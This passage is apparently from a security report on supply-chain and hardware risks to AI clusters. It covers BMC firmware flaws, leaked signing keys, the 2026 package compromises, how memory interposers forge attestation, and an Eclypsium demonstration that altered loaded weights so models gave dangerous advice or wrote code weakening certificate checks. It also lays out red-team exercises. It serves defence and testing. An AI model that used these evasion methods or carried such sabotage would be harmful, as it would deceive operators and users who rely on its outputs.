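The flaw matters to AI developers because it also affected boards used in AI servers. Binarly tested its attacks on two general-purpose boards, but Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the 2026 flaws lists the X14DBG-LC+ and X14DBG-LC among the affected products. The first supports NVIDIA's HGX B200, an assembly of accelerators for AI servers, according to Supermicro's *X14DBG-LC+ (For SuperServer Only)*. The second supports the newer B300, according to Supermicro's *X14DBG-LC (For SuperServer Only)*. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the 2025 flaws had also listed both boards as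 affected by CVE-2025-6198, so a company that had installed the fix for it was still exposed to the 2026 flaws.

The attacker needs administrator access to the BMC, which keeps the severity score at 7.2 out of 10. This requirement is a real barrier for an outsider on the internet, but a much lower one for someone at the factory or a technician who sets up the server before delivery. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* notes that an attacker could also trick a legitimate administrator into installing the file.

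Ivanov's 2025 study also found a gap in the start-up check on the X13SEM-F board, whose documentation advertises a root of trust. The BMC verified only the bootloader, the small program that starts first, and not the operating system kernel that the bootloader then loaded, so Ivanov's altered kernel ran.

Two weaknesses remained after the last patch. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, so the vulnerable older versions still have valid signatures, and the BMC rejects them only because their regions are in places that the new code doesn't allow. On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro also put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier ones ran in a more protected environment. An attacker who already controls that operating system might be able to switch off the new checks.

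### BMC flaws at other vendors

Supermicro is probably not much worse than its competitors, although Binarly has studied it more closely than most. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), which HD Moore of the security company runZero presented in August 2026, covers BMCs and similar management devices. His team examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, using language models for much of the analysis, and confirmed 123 findings, nine of them critical, across 31 vendors. Most can be exploited only with a valid login, but four combinations of flaws, in the products of three vendors, let an attacker take control without one.

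Several of the findings concern update checks. One vendor's BMC seemed to protect its firmware only with a checksum, which catches accidental errors but not tampering, since anyone can recompute it. Another read the key for verifying signatures from a file that a user could replace. A third had a flaw in its verification code that an attacker could trigger. TechSpot reports that attackers with limited access could in some cases install older or deliberately backdoored BMC firmware.

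Moore also describes how a counterfeit or second-hand component could attack a BMC. The BMC queries connected parts, such as GPUs, network cards and power supplies, for information about themselves, and nothing on this path verifies that a part is genuine. The component could exploit errors in the code that reads its responses.

His estimates of how many devices are vulnerable depend heavily on what he counts. On company networks, the new findings raised the share of management devices that someone could take over without a password from 8 to 29 percent of about 130,000. On the public internet, the share rose from 2 to 23 percent of about 125,000 devices, but more than a fifth of the devices that answered were decoys for attackers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* puts the share of exposed BMCs with at least one of the flaws at 54 percent.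 AI clusters normally keep their BMCs on a separate management network, so the company network figures are closer to their situation, although they come from ordinary companies.

OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, is relevant to AI data centers because hyperscalers use it, as do Dell, NVIDIA and Supermicro in some products, according to Moore. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists it among the affected systems but withholds technical details until the vendors have had time to respond. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), published in September, describes critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers get past the login or gain extra privileges. Moore's slides also include NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, in a chart of how far an attacker could get on different products. Supermicro's B200 board has four connectors for BlueField cards.

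### Opportunities and attacks

Binarly's surveys count devices on which altered firmware could pass the check, not devices on which anyone has installed it. Someone with a leaked Boot Guard key still needs write access to the firmware chip of the right machine.

The percentages also describe only images that researchers could collect from vendors' download pages or from people who uploaded them, so they probably exclude firmware that a hyperscaler writes for its own servers. A share of images doesn't translate into a share of machines. If 10 percent of images contain a test key, an AI developer with 10,000 identical servers has the key on either all of them or none.

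| Finding | Bearing on an AI cluster |
|---|---|
| LC/FC keys, 2022 | Slight, since Alder Lake is a processor for PCs |
| MSI keys, 2023 | Slight, since MSI mainly sells PCs |
| Clevo keys, 2025 | None known beyond laptops |
| PKfail, 2024 | Possible, since some server products used the same keys |
| Supermicro test key, 2024 | Serious if the private half ever leaks |
| Supermicro update check, 2025–2026 | Direct, since it affected boards for B200 and B300 accelerators |
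| AMD microcode, 2025 | Direct where EPYC processors run the servers |
| runZero's BMC findings, 2026 | Direct where the cluster uses an affected BMC |

Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use of the flaws in its update check. In the public entry for one of the 2026 flaws, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, CISA rated the technical impact "total" and marked exploitation as "none". The second rating means that nobody had reported an attack. It isn't strong evidence that none occurred, because a successful attacker controls the BMC, which reports on its own state. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware discovered in 2021 in the BMCs of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, which survived reinstallation of the operating system and faked firmware upgrades to stay in place. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) notes that in June 2025 a different BMC flaw became the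 first that CISA added to its list of vulnerabilities with known exploitation.

Public leaks are also a biased sample of stolen keys, because the public mostly hears about the keys that someone published. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and released two of its code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. These keys are separate from the ones an accelerator uses to check its firmware, but the theft shows that an outsider could reach signing material at the main supplier of AI chips. Lapsus$ published what it had because it wanted attention and money. A state that copied an accelerator vendor's firmware key would have no reason to publish it.

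### What a tester could check

Public keys aren't secret, so a tester can fairly easily extract the ones a fleet trusts from its firmware images and compare them with the published lists of leaked and test keys. For BMCs, Moore has released a free scanner, OOBscan, that looks for the weaknesses he documented. The images don't show which keys the factory burned into the fuses. To read those, the tester needs a server and probably the vendor's help.

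The tester should also compare installed firmware versions with the vendor's list of fixes. On Supermicro's B200 and B300 boards, for example, the BMC firmware should be at least version 01.04.00.07. The BMC reports its own version number, so this check assumes that the BMC has not been compromised. Attestation can provide better evidence if the component that signs the report has not been compromised either.

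It is harder to determine whether a vendor can withdraw a key, but outsiders can check part of this. Ivanov compared the public keys in old and new firmware images and found that Supermicro hadn't replaced its keys. On a spare server, a tester can try to install an older version that the vendor signed and later found to be vulnerable. If the server accepts it, an attacker could undo the fix in the same way.

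The vendor would have to answer the remaining questions, such as whether the chip has a spare key slot and how many products depend on each key. Vendors differ widely in how many keys they use. Binarly's count of platform keys from 2021 to 2024 includes 154 different ones in Lenovo's firmware, six in Acer's and four in Supermicro's. A vendor with few keys can guard each more carefully, but losing one exposes many more machines.

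No test on a server can show whether someone has copied the vendor's private signing key, because copying it changes nothing on the server. The vendor may have records of who could use the key and what its hardware security module signed, but those records would not cover a copy made before the key went into the module.

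## Software inventories, build records and reproducible builds as evidence

A signature check can't reveal tampering that happened before the vendor signed the file. To learn what happened before signing, a tester needs other records from the vendor: a list of the software's components, a signed account of how the vendor built it, or enough information for someone else to rebuild it.

### How each record is made

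A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a piece of software, usually with each one's supplier and version. Build tools can write the list while they assemble the program. A scanner can produce one later by looking for recognizable pieces in the finished file, but it is more likely to miss something. An SBOM is most useful after somebody discovers a bad component, because the operator can quickly find every machine that has it. It does little to reveal a new attack, since a tampered component normally keeps its name and version number.

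Build provenance is a signed record of how, where and from what source someone built software. The usual format comes from the in-toto project. A record in this format identifies the finished file by its hash and names the source repository, the build service and the settings. Many open-source projects sign these records through Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to protect a long-lived key. The build service proves its identity with a short-lived token, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs the record. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, so a thief who misuses the service leaves a trace, unlike someone who signs firmware with a stolen key on their own computer.

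SLSA, an industry standard for build security, grades provenance (the record of how software was built) by how hard it is to fake. Build Level 1 (L1) requires only that the record exist. At L2, a hosted build service signs it. At L3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing key. According to SLSA (2026), the customer trusts every developer who can influence the build at L2, but trusts the build platform instead at L3. Neither level shows that the source code is harmless.

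A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical file whenever the same source is compiled. Developers have to remove everything that varies between machines, such as timestamps and the order of files, and tell others which compiler version to use. Independent people can then compile the source and compare hashes. For signed firmware, they have to remove the signature before comparing, because they can't reproduce it.

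If the builders' hashes match, an attacker would have had to tamper with all their machines in the same way or put the malicious code in something they share, such as the source code or the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in 1984 how a compiler could insert a back door into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without leaving anything suspicious in the source.

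### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence tampered with Orion, a network management program from the Texas company SolarWinds. Their malware ran on the company's build server. When the compiler started on Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds signed the result and shipped it as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Nobody noticed until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

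An SBOM would have looked normal, because the back door was in Orion's own code and not in an added component. Provenance from the compromised build server would have listed the right repository and machine. Compiling the same source on a clean machine would have produced a different file, but only SolarWinds had the source. The company later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

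XZ Utils is a compression library found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for about two years and became a maintainer, after several other accounts had pressed the original maintainer to accept help. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan used this position to release two versions with a back door into the standard remote-login program. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test files in the public repository, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions download and compile.

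Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in late March because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached only test versions of the major distributions.

An SBOM would have correctly listed XZ Utils 5.6.1. A reproducible build would have matched, because recompiling the release archive would have produced the same malicious library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, as would requiring a build service to create every archive directly from the repository. But Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository too and hoped nobody would read it, just as nobody had looked closely at the test files.

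SLSA's newer Source Track records who wrote a change and whether the project's review rules were followed. This hinders a lone attacker, but a patient intelligence service could supply a second contributor to approve the first one's work.

### The 2026 compromises of packages that AI companies use

In the spring of 2026, attackers altered several popular open-source packages, and at least two of the attacks reached OpenAI. The first victim was LiteLLM, a Python package that programs use to send requests to different companies' language models. The attackers got a token to publish LiteLLM releases by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that companies use to check their supply chains and that is also widely used to generate SBOMs. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign, by a group called TeamPCP, through several other companies' tools.

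PyPI, the public index of Python packages, reports in its *Incident Report* (2026) that users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with about 1,700 normally for all versions of the package. The ratio fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installations fetch whatever version is newest. The malware stole passwords and keys. Telnyx, another package hit a few days later, was exposed for three hours and 42 minutes.

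Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, was one of the companies hacked through LiteLLM. According to Tom's Hardware, information from that hack helped outsiders guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, and start using it. They could send the model requests, which is much more limited access than having its weights. Still, one altered package at a contractor was enough to expose details that Anthropic had kept private.

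At the end of March, an attacker hijacked the account of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for communicating with web servers, and published two versions containing a back door. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI told customers that an automated process it uses to sign its Mac apps "downloaded and executed a malicious version of Axios", in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. That process had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software.

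The attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages for building websites, is the most instructive for a tester because the malicious packages had valid provenance. On May 11, an attacker sent the project a proposed change containing malicious code, and a badly configured process ran it. The code planted files in a cache that the project's release process later used. During the release, the planted code took a short-lived identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. Each had a genuine Sigstore signature and named the correct repository and build process. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral.

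The SLSA project points out that the build service met only L2, not L3 as several reports had said, and that the isolation required at L3 would have kept the planted files out of the release. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its explanation fits the steps of the attack. It also concedes that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted build, the record can be accurate while the product is malicious. Both release runs failed because an automated test caught a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. Nobody had set an alarm for packages published from failed runs.

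Malware from the TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and confirmed that the attackers had taken a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to its report *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, which the company replaced. OpenAI could check whether anyone had misused the Mac certificate because Apple has to approve each signed app before Macs will open it normally, which leaves a record. OpenAI found no evidence that its production systems or intellectual property had been compromised. The finding is probably right, but the public has only the company's own account.

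After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun to block recently published packages, but the two computers had not yet received that setting. A three-day delay, which PyPI gives as an example, would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Axios, which were available for only a few hours. It would not have stopped the poisoned SolarWinds updates, which circulated for months. A delay works when other people find the malware before it ends, and a state targeting one developer's driver supplier would try to prevent that.

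### Which record would have exposed which attack

The table assumes that someone had the record and checked it before installing the software. It includes the fake PyTorch component from 2022, which had the same name as a genuine one.

| Attack | SBOM | Build provenance | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | No, the real build server made the file | Yes, but only SolarWinds had the source |
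| PyTorch component, 2022 | No, the name was right | Yes, it came from the wrong source | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No | Only with a rule that archives come straight from the repository | No, unless built from the repository |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | No | Only if earlier releases had it | Yes, the package didn't match its source |
| Axios, 2026 | Perhaps, a new dependency appeared | Yes, the usual record was missing | Yes |
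| TanStack, 2026 | No | No, the record was valid | Yes |

A missing record is a warning only if people expect the record to exist. Axios normally published provenance and the malicious versions had none, according to *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on the small security blog AutoDoc Security Notes. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for publishing directly from a build service only after the attack, so its customers would probably have seen nothing odd about a release without provenance. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes a mismatch between LiteLLM's public source and the published package. Anyone could have found it, but hardly anyone compares the two before installing an update.

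Rebuilding does best in the table, but outsiders can do it less often than any other check. On an AI cluster, whether they can do it depends mostly on what Nvidia publishes.

### What a tester can get for an AI cluster

In May 2022, Nvidia published the source code of its driver's kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. Its Blackwell data-center GPUs work only with this open version. But the modules need a matching closed firmware file for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU that has taken over much of the driver's work. Outsiders can therefore read more of the driver than before, but an important part of it has moved into firmware that only Nvidia can compile.

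| Component | Source code | Can an outsider rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel modules | Public | Yes |
| GSP and other GPU firmware | Closed | No |
| CUDA driver library and math libraries | Closed | No |
| CUDA compiler | Based on the open LLVM project, with closed parts | No |
| NCCL, which moves data between GPUs | Public | Yes |
| Slurm, a common cluster scheduler | Public | Yes |
| PyTorch | Public | Yes, but it still needs the closed CUDA libraries |
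| BMC firmware | Sometimes based on OpenBMC | Rarely, because vendors add closed parts |

"Yes" in the table means that an outsider can compile a working version. Reproducing the exact file that the vendor distributes is harder, and most of these projects don't promise it. Many operators compile the open parts themselves, so they don't need to match the vendor's file. They no longer depend on the vendor's build server for those parts, but they have to protect their own, which would be as attractive a target as the one at SolarWinds. Smith and Ingram cite a 2024 finding that mistakes in the build pipeline of TensorFlow, Google's AI framework, would have let an attacker produce malicious releases.

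Nvidia signs the container images in its software catalog and supplies SBOMs for some of them. It doesn't appear to publish an SBOM or build provenance for its GPU firmware or closed driver. A tester could use an SBOM for the GSP firmware to identify its open-source libraries and check them for known flaws, but not to examine code that Nvidia or an intruder had written. To check that code, the tester would need Nvidia's source code, compilers and build settings. Even full access might not be enough, as British reviewers found when they tried to match Huawei's source code to its finished software.

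A simpler check needs no help from Nvidia. A tester can hash the driver and firmware files on a sample of servers and compare the hashes with those of the files other customers received. If they match, nobody sent this developer a special version. This would expose a poisoned update aimed at one company, as a careful state might attempt, but not one sent to everybody. The developer's installation records also help, especially lock files, which fix the exact version and hash of every package. They show which files the developer meant to install on the day of an attack, and the tester can check whether the servers have them.

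Model files need the same treatment as software because some older formats can run code when a program opens them. Smith and Ingram note that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. A developer that trains its own models but downloads others for comparison can let in malware this way without installing any package.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

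A tester with a complete set of these records could still miss the paths that the security startup Cathedral found into sensitive Anthropic systems. In October 2026, Cathedral, which was founded by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found these paths in less than 12 hours. The agents used vulnerabilities in other companies' administrative and sales software. According to a draft report that The Washington Post reviewed, they reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about advanced models.

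*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the researchers had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said they had first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed, and had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told reporters its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the testing program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

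Both companies have something to gain from their version. Cathedral, for example, sells security tools. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reading the draft at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

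As far as anyone has said, the flaws were ordinary mistakes, not the result of tampering. If so, provenance records and an independent rebuild would have shown nothing wrong. An SBOM might have listed a component with a known flaw, but outsiders can't check because neither side has named the products.

The case shows little about training clusters. Cathedral did not report reaching one, and if its account is right, it held back, so it may not have tried everything it could. The days of failed direct attempts are mildly reassuring about Anthropic's own software, but a startup bound by bug-bounty rules is far weaker than the attackers RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand.

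The business systems could also help a state plan an interdiction. An interdiction team has to know what a company is buying, from whom and when it will arrive, and companies discuss these details in meetings and messages. Nobody has reported that Cathedral saw any purchasing records for servers.

### What current rules require vendors to hand over

CISA publishes the elements that a useful SBOM should contain. The original list, from 2021, includes basic facts such as each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. CISA's August 2025 draft adds each component's hash and license, the tool that made the SBOM, and whether the SBOM was made before, during or after the build. The hash matters most for detecting tampering, because without it a buyer can't tell an altered component from a genuine one with the same version number. These are recommendations, and a private buyer gets an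 SBOM only if its contract requires one.

In January 2026, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-05, which dropped a 2022 requirement that US federal agencies collect a signed form from software vendors stating that they followed secure development practices. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, including whether to ask for the form or an SBOM. Testers lose little from this change, because the form described a company's general practices, and an honest vendor could have signed it without knowing that an intruder was on its build server.

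The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers hardware as well as software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 11, 2027, they must also draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components. They don't have to publish it or give it to customers, although regulators can demand it. A server vendor may therefore have an SBOM for a European regulator that it won't share with an AI developer in California.

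The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have also worked on SBOMs for AI, which would list models and datasets along with ordinary software. Their voluntary guidance could help a tester find out where a downloaded model came from, but it doesn't require an accelerator vendor to disclose how it builds its firmware.

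## What tests on running AI servers can and cannot show

Vendors' records describe software before anyone installs it. For evidence about a running server, testers depend mostly on attestation, a signed report of the firmware and settings a device is using. A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, can add evidence about whether the defenses work.

### How attestation works

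An accelerator leaves the factory with a private key that is supposed to stay inside the chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. At start-up, the root of trust computes a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of firmware before running it. To check the device, a verifier sends it a random number, and the device returns a report containing the measurements, its settings and that number, signed with the private key. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse a report from before the tampering.

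The verifier checks that the certificate comes from the manufacturer, that the signature is valid, and that each measurement matches the manufacturer's reference value for that firmware version. NVIDIA runs a service that does this for its GPUs and combines the GPU's report with one from the server's main processor. If all the checks pass, another service can release the secrets the server needs, such as the key that decrypts the model weights.

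Attestation also works for the software that runs the model. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the kernel, a driver or the program that serves the model changes the measurements, and someone has to record and approve the new ones before the keys become available again. If someone loaded altered firmware onto a device in a warehouse, attestation would probably expose it. The device would accept firmware signed with a stolen vendor key, but attestation could still expose it because its hash would not match any reference value.

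Attestation depends on the manufacturer, which designed the circuit that computes the hashes, handled the private keys and published the reference values. A hardware Trojan doesn't change any measurement because it isn't firmware, and a Trojan in the root of trust could make the device report whatever hashes the attacker wanted. An intruder in the manufacturer's build system, as at SolarWinds, could insert malicious code into an official release, and the manufacturer would publish the hash of the malicious file as the correct value. Customers can compare the hashes themselves instead of using NVIDIA's service, but they still need NVIDIA's reference values.

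Attestation also covers only some of a server's parts. The verifier described in NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* examines evidence about the processor, the GPU, the firmware and the software image. A component that an interdiction team solders to the board produces no such evidence, and neither does a tampered cable.

### Why the GPU's protection depends on the host processor

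Attestation is one half of confidential computing, a set of hardware features meant to protect a program's data from whoever runs the server. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access by the rest of the system, including the administrator. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An AI developer that rents servers could use them to protect its model weights from the cloud provider's staff.

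NVIDIA's GPUs can join such a protected area but can't create one alone. With both the H100 and the newer Blackwell GPUs, the weights pass through the host processor's memory on their way to the GPU, so the host has to protect them until they arrive. In a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA also leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, although Blackwell GPUs can encrypt them.

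NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes protections that should stop a host administrator from reading the weights and an attacker from copying them off a disk. The protections do not cover physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use), flaws in the program that runs the model, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. It adds that customers with high security needs may still want source code reviews, outside audits or evidence from reproducible builds.

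An interdiction team has physical access to the hardware, so testers are most concerned about physical tampering, which NVIDIA explicitly excludes from its product's security promises. Such exclusions are normal, but a tester who reports that attestation succeeded should also say that the result assumes nobody has physically tampered with the machine.

### Cheap devices on the memory lines

Three academic attacks from 2025 showed that a physical attack can require little equipment. In each, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, where it could observe or redirect data traveling to and from the processor.

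| Attack | Researchers | Cost | Memory type | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Under $50 | DDR4 | Redirected memory traffic to get at protected data |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Forged Intel attestations and passed NVIDIA's |

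KU Leuven says its device costs less than 50 euros, and Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000. These figures cover parts and second-hand instruments, but not the months of expert work behind the attacks.

All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. An eavesdropper who learns which encrypted text corresponds to which value can therefore recognize the value when it reappears. WireTap used this to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with the key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data the hardware was supposed to protect.

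*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of these attacks to AI clusters because it worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers report that earlier work had put the cost of a setup for attacking DDR5 at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign reports for unprotected machines. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running unprotected AI workloads, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They don't report extracting a key from a GPU. The weak point was the host processor, whose report is supposed to show that the GPU belongs to a protected server.

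Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires access to the memory slots and control of the operating system's kernel. Chuang and colleagues needed kernel control to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could observe. A cloud provider's technician might have both kinds of access, but a thief who got into the building for an hour probably wouldn't.

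Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and Intel (2025) wrote that the new research did not change its own position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel's older version of SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

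Some operators now accept attestations only from machines in known locations or from listed processors. This is easier for an AI developer, which can list every processor it has bought, than for the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues attacked, where strangers can connect their own computers. The list would keep out a forged machine elsewhere, but not a server that someone altered during shipping, because its processor would be on the list.

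The TEE.fail setup would make a poor hardware implant because it uses a logic analyzer, a laboratory instrument that would be hard to hide in a delivered server. An interdiction team could instead extract a server's key during shipping and remove the equipment, leaving nothing for an inspector to find. A developer could probably prevent this by making each server generate new attestation keys after delivery, and a tester can check whether the servers do so.

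### Changing a model after the checks

Attestation usually happens once, when a program starts. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on a demonstration with NVIDIA of what can happen afterwards. Lyngaas (2026) first reported the demonstration for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

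The attack targeted the copy of the model in the server's memory and left the model file on disk unchanged. Once a server has loaded the weights and instructions into host or GPU memory, a component with enough privileges can change them "after the normal verification steps have completed", according to the passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). This assumes an attacker who already controls such a component beneath the model. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

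The researchers changed some of the weights remotely. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay home, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it. Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA, and two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

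Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes such a compromise as outside the view of "traditional security controls". That is plausible for the most common safeguards. The model file's hash would still match because the file hasn't changed, an attestation made at start-up would describe the server as it was before the attack, and the program serving the model would keep running normally.

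NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. That is reasonable for a server with confidential computing switched on, since the host then can't write to the protected memory in the ordinary way. But it doesn't apply to servers with the feature off, or to the physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes from its threat model.

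Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells a platform that checks the hardware and firmware of AI data centers, and it joined NVIDIA's program for startups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA sells the protections it recommends. The central claim is still hard to dispute, because software that can write to a model's memory can change the model. But the demonstration doesn't show how likely an attacker is to gain that access.

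*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. An operator would notice that quickly. The subtler changes in the Eclypsium report are more worrying. Geller quotes its example of a model biased toward "weakening certificate validation" in the code it writes. If a developer used such a model to write its own software, the sabotage could spread beyond the altered server.

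A finished model's weights stay the same while it answers questions, so an operator could hash them in memory every hour and compare the results. This check depends on trusting the component that reads the memory, because a compromised host could return the expected hash. Training is harder to check because the weights change at every step, so there is no reference hash to compare against.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has proposed a framework for attestation that continues while the server runs. According to Invary, a company that sells runtime security, the framework has three layers of evidence covering the hardware and firmware, the installed software, and the system's behavior after launch. Continuous checks would give an attacker less time to make changes unnoticed, but they would still rely on reports from inside the server.

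### What a red team can test on a live cluster

Red teams can try to defeat defenses that inspection can't test. NVIDIA's offensive security team did this with BMC firmware when it built the nine exploits mentioned earlier. To test a developer's cluster, a team would start with spare servers of the same model, since a crashed machine can interrupt a training run on thousands of others.

| Test | What a pass shows | What could still be present |
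|---|---|---|
| Offer altered, unsigned firmware to the BMC, GPU and network card | The devices refuse it | Malicious firmware with a valid signature |
| Try to reach BMCs from an ordinary server | The management network is closed to that route | An implant attached directly to a BMC |
| Request the weights' key from a server with unapproved software | The key service enforces attestation | A chip Trojan in a server that passes |
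| Install harmless test implants | Staff can find those devices | A device built to avoid their checks |

The BMC test needs to cover both the management network and the internal connection that a server's operating system often has to its own BMC. According to Cybersecurity News, a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC software let attackers bypass its login through that internal connection. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, and CISA listed it as exploited that June. A tester who checks only the firewall around the management network would miss an attacker who starts on the server itself.

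To test attestation, the team boots a spare server with an outdated driver or an unapproved kernel and requests the key from the key-release service. It can then try again with the GPU report from one server and the processor report from another, since Chuang and colleagues succeeded with a borrowed GPU report. If the service releases a key in either case, the developer has attestation but doesn't enforce it. A refusal would not rule out the full TEE.fail attack, in which the attacker forges the processor's report with a genuine signing key.

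A test that the server fails is more informative than one it passes, because a failure identifies a route that an attacker could use today and that the developer can close. A pass shows that the testing team couldn't get in by that route in the time it had. An implant that is already in the server doesn't have to get in, and it may not use any of the routes the team tried.

The implant may also interfere with the tests, as the iLOBleed malware did by faking firmware upgrades. Reading the firmware chip directly with separate equipment avoids relying on data from the BMC, but it requires opening the server.

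### Designing a planted-implant exercise

Of these tests, only the planted-implant exercise measures detection. The organizers secretly make harmless changes to some servers and record how many of the altered servers the staff find. The design below uses invented numbers to show how much such an exercise could establish.

The organizers choose 50 servers at random from a new delivery. They alter 40 of them, making each of these changes to ten servers: an older BMC firmware version with a valid signature, a network card whose serial number isn't in the purchase records, a small device that sends a harmless message to the organizers' address, and a dummy interposer under a memory module. They open the other ten servers and close them without changing anything. If staff flag the unaltered servers as often as the altered ones, the staff are probably reacting to disturbed packaging, which a professional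 interdiction team would take care not to leave.

Only a few people know about the exercise, including someone with the authority to stop it. They keep a sealed list of every altered server, set a date for removing the devices, and keep real model weights off the machines until then. If staff find a device that isn't on the list, the organizers know at once that it may be a real implant, which everyone might otherwise assume was part of the exercise.

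The staff follow their usual procedures for accepting and running servers. The organizers record which check caught each device, how long it took, how many unaltered servers staff flagged, and whether the finder preserved the device and its custody record or just threw it away. The results might look like this:

| Planted change | Check that should catch it | Found | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
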